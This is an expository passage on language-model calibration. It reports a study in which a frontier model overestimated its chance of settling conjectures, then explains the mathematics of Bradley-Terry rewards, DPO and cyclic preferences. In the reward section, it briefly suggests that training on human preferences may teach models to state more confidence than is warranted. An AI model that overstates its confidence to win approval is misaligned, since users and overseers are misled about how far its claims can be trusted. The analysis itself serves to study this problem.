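On very hard problems, overconfidence can still be extreme. In August 2026, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 unsolved conjectures from geometric analysis and state its probability of settling each one, which had to be at least 50 per cent. After they removed problems that were already solved or badly stated, 87 remained. The model had settled nine of these by September 1, with proofs checked in the proof language Lean.

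| Stated probability | Conjectures | Average stated | Share settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.53 | 0.05 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.90 | 0 |

The average stated probability was 0.62, but the success rate was 0.10. The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 from stating 0.5 every time. The ranking was still informative. When a conjecture that the model settled was paired with one that it did not, the settled one had the higher stated probability in about 71 per cent of pairs. Relabelling the probabilities could therefore remove much of the error, although nine successes are too few to fit a relabelling reliably.

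The design somewhat exaggerates the model's overconfidence. If a list includes only conjectures that the model rates above 50 per cent, the model will have overrated more of them than it underrated, so it would probably look less overconfident on a list someone else chose.

### Reward as the log-odds of preference

Many qualities of an answer, such as helpfulness, have no automatic check. Developers instead show people two answers to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. The Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns such comparisons into scores. It gives each answer a single score r, called its reward in this setting, and assumes that

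P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B).

Training minimises the logistic loss −ln σ(r_A − r_B) when people prefer A. This is the two-class problem again, with the pair as the input and the difference in reward as the score. The difference that minimises the expected loss is therefore the log-odds that people prefer A. If 75 per cent of people prefer A, this difference is ln 3, or about 1.10. As with softmax scores, adding a constant to every reward for a prompt does not change the loss, so a reward of 2 has no meaning by itself.

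The reward measures what people prefer, which may differ from what is true. If 60 per cent of people prefer a confident wording to a hedged one with the same content, the confident wording gets 0.41 more reward. Michael and colleagues suggest that training on such preferences may teach models to state more confidence than they should.

Direct preference optimisation, the method behind the overconfident Mistral model, applies the same logistic loss without a separate reward model. It sets the reward of an answer to β ln(π/π₀), where π is the model's probability of giving the answer, π₀ is that probability before this training, and β is a constant. The loss is proper for the probability that people prefer A to B, but not for the probability that an answer is correct. With β = 0.1, a common setting, fitting a 75 per cent preference for A multiplies the model's odds of writing A instead of B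 by 3^10, or about 59,000, so a model that fits preference probabilities accurately can become nearly certain of one answer.

### Preferences that no reward can represent

Giving each answer a single reward restricts the possible preferences, because r_A − r_C must equal the sum of r_A − r_B and r_B − r_C. If 75 per cent prefer A to B and 75 per cent prefer B to C, the odds multiply to 9 to 1, so 90 per cent must prefer A to C. If only 80 per cent do, no rewards fit all three preferences. With all three pairs equally common in the data, the rewards with the lowest logistic loss imply preferences of 70, 70 and 85 per cent instead of the true 75, 75 and 80.

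Cyclic preferences cause a more serious failure. Suppose 75 per cent prefer A to B, 75 per cent prefer B to C, and 75 per cent prefer C to A. The log-odds around the cycle sum to 3.30, but the differences r_A − r_B, r_B − r_C and r_C − r_A always sum to zero. If all three pairs are equally common, the loss is lowest when the three rewards are equal, and the model then predicts 50 per cent for every pair. Its average loss is 0.693, compared with 0.562 for the true preferences, and more data can't remove the difference.

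Majority preferences can form a cycle even when each person's ranking is consistent. Suppose a third of people rank the answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

When preferences are cyclic, the rewards also depend on which pairs people compare. Suppose that, in the 75 per cent cycle, nobody compares A with B. The model fits the other two pairs exactly, with r_B − r_C and r_C − r_A both equal to 1.10. It then predicts that 90 per cent prefer B to A, when 75 per cent prefer A to B. If the preferences had fitted the Bradley-Terry model, leaving out that pair would not have changed the rewards.

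A model that takes both answers as input and outputs one score for the pair avoids the restriction. If the model is flexible enough, minimising the logistic loss recovers the log-odds of preference for every pair, even when the preferences form a cycle. But the model no longer gives each answer a separate reward that further training could maximise, and in a cycle there is no answer that a majority prefers to each of the others.
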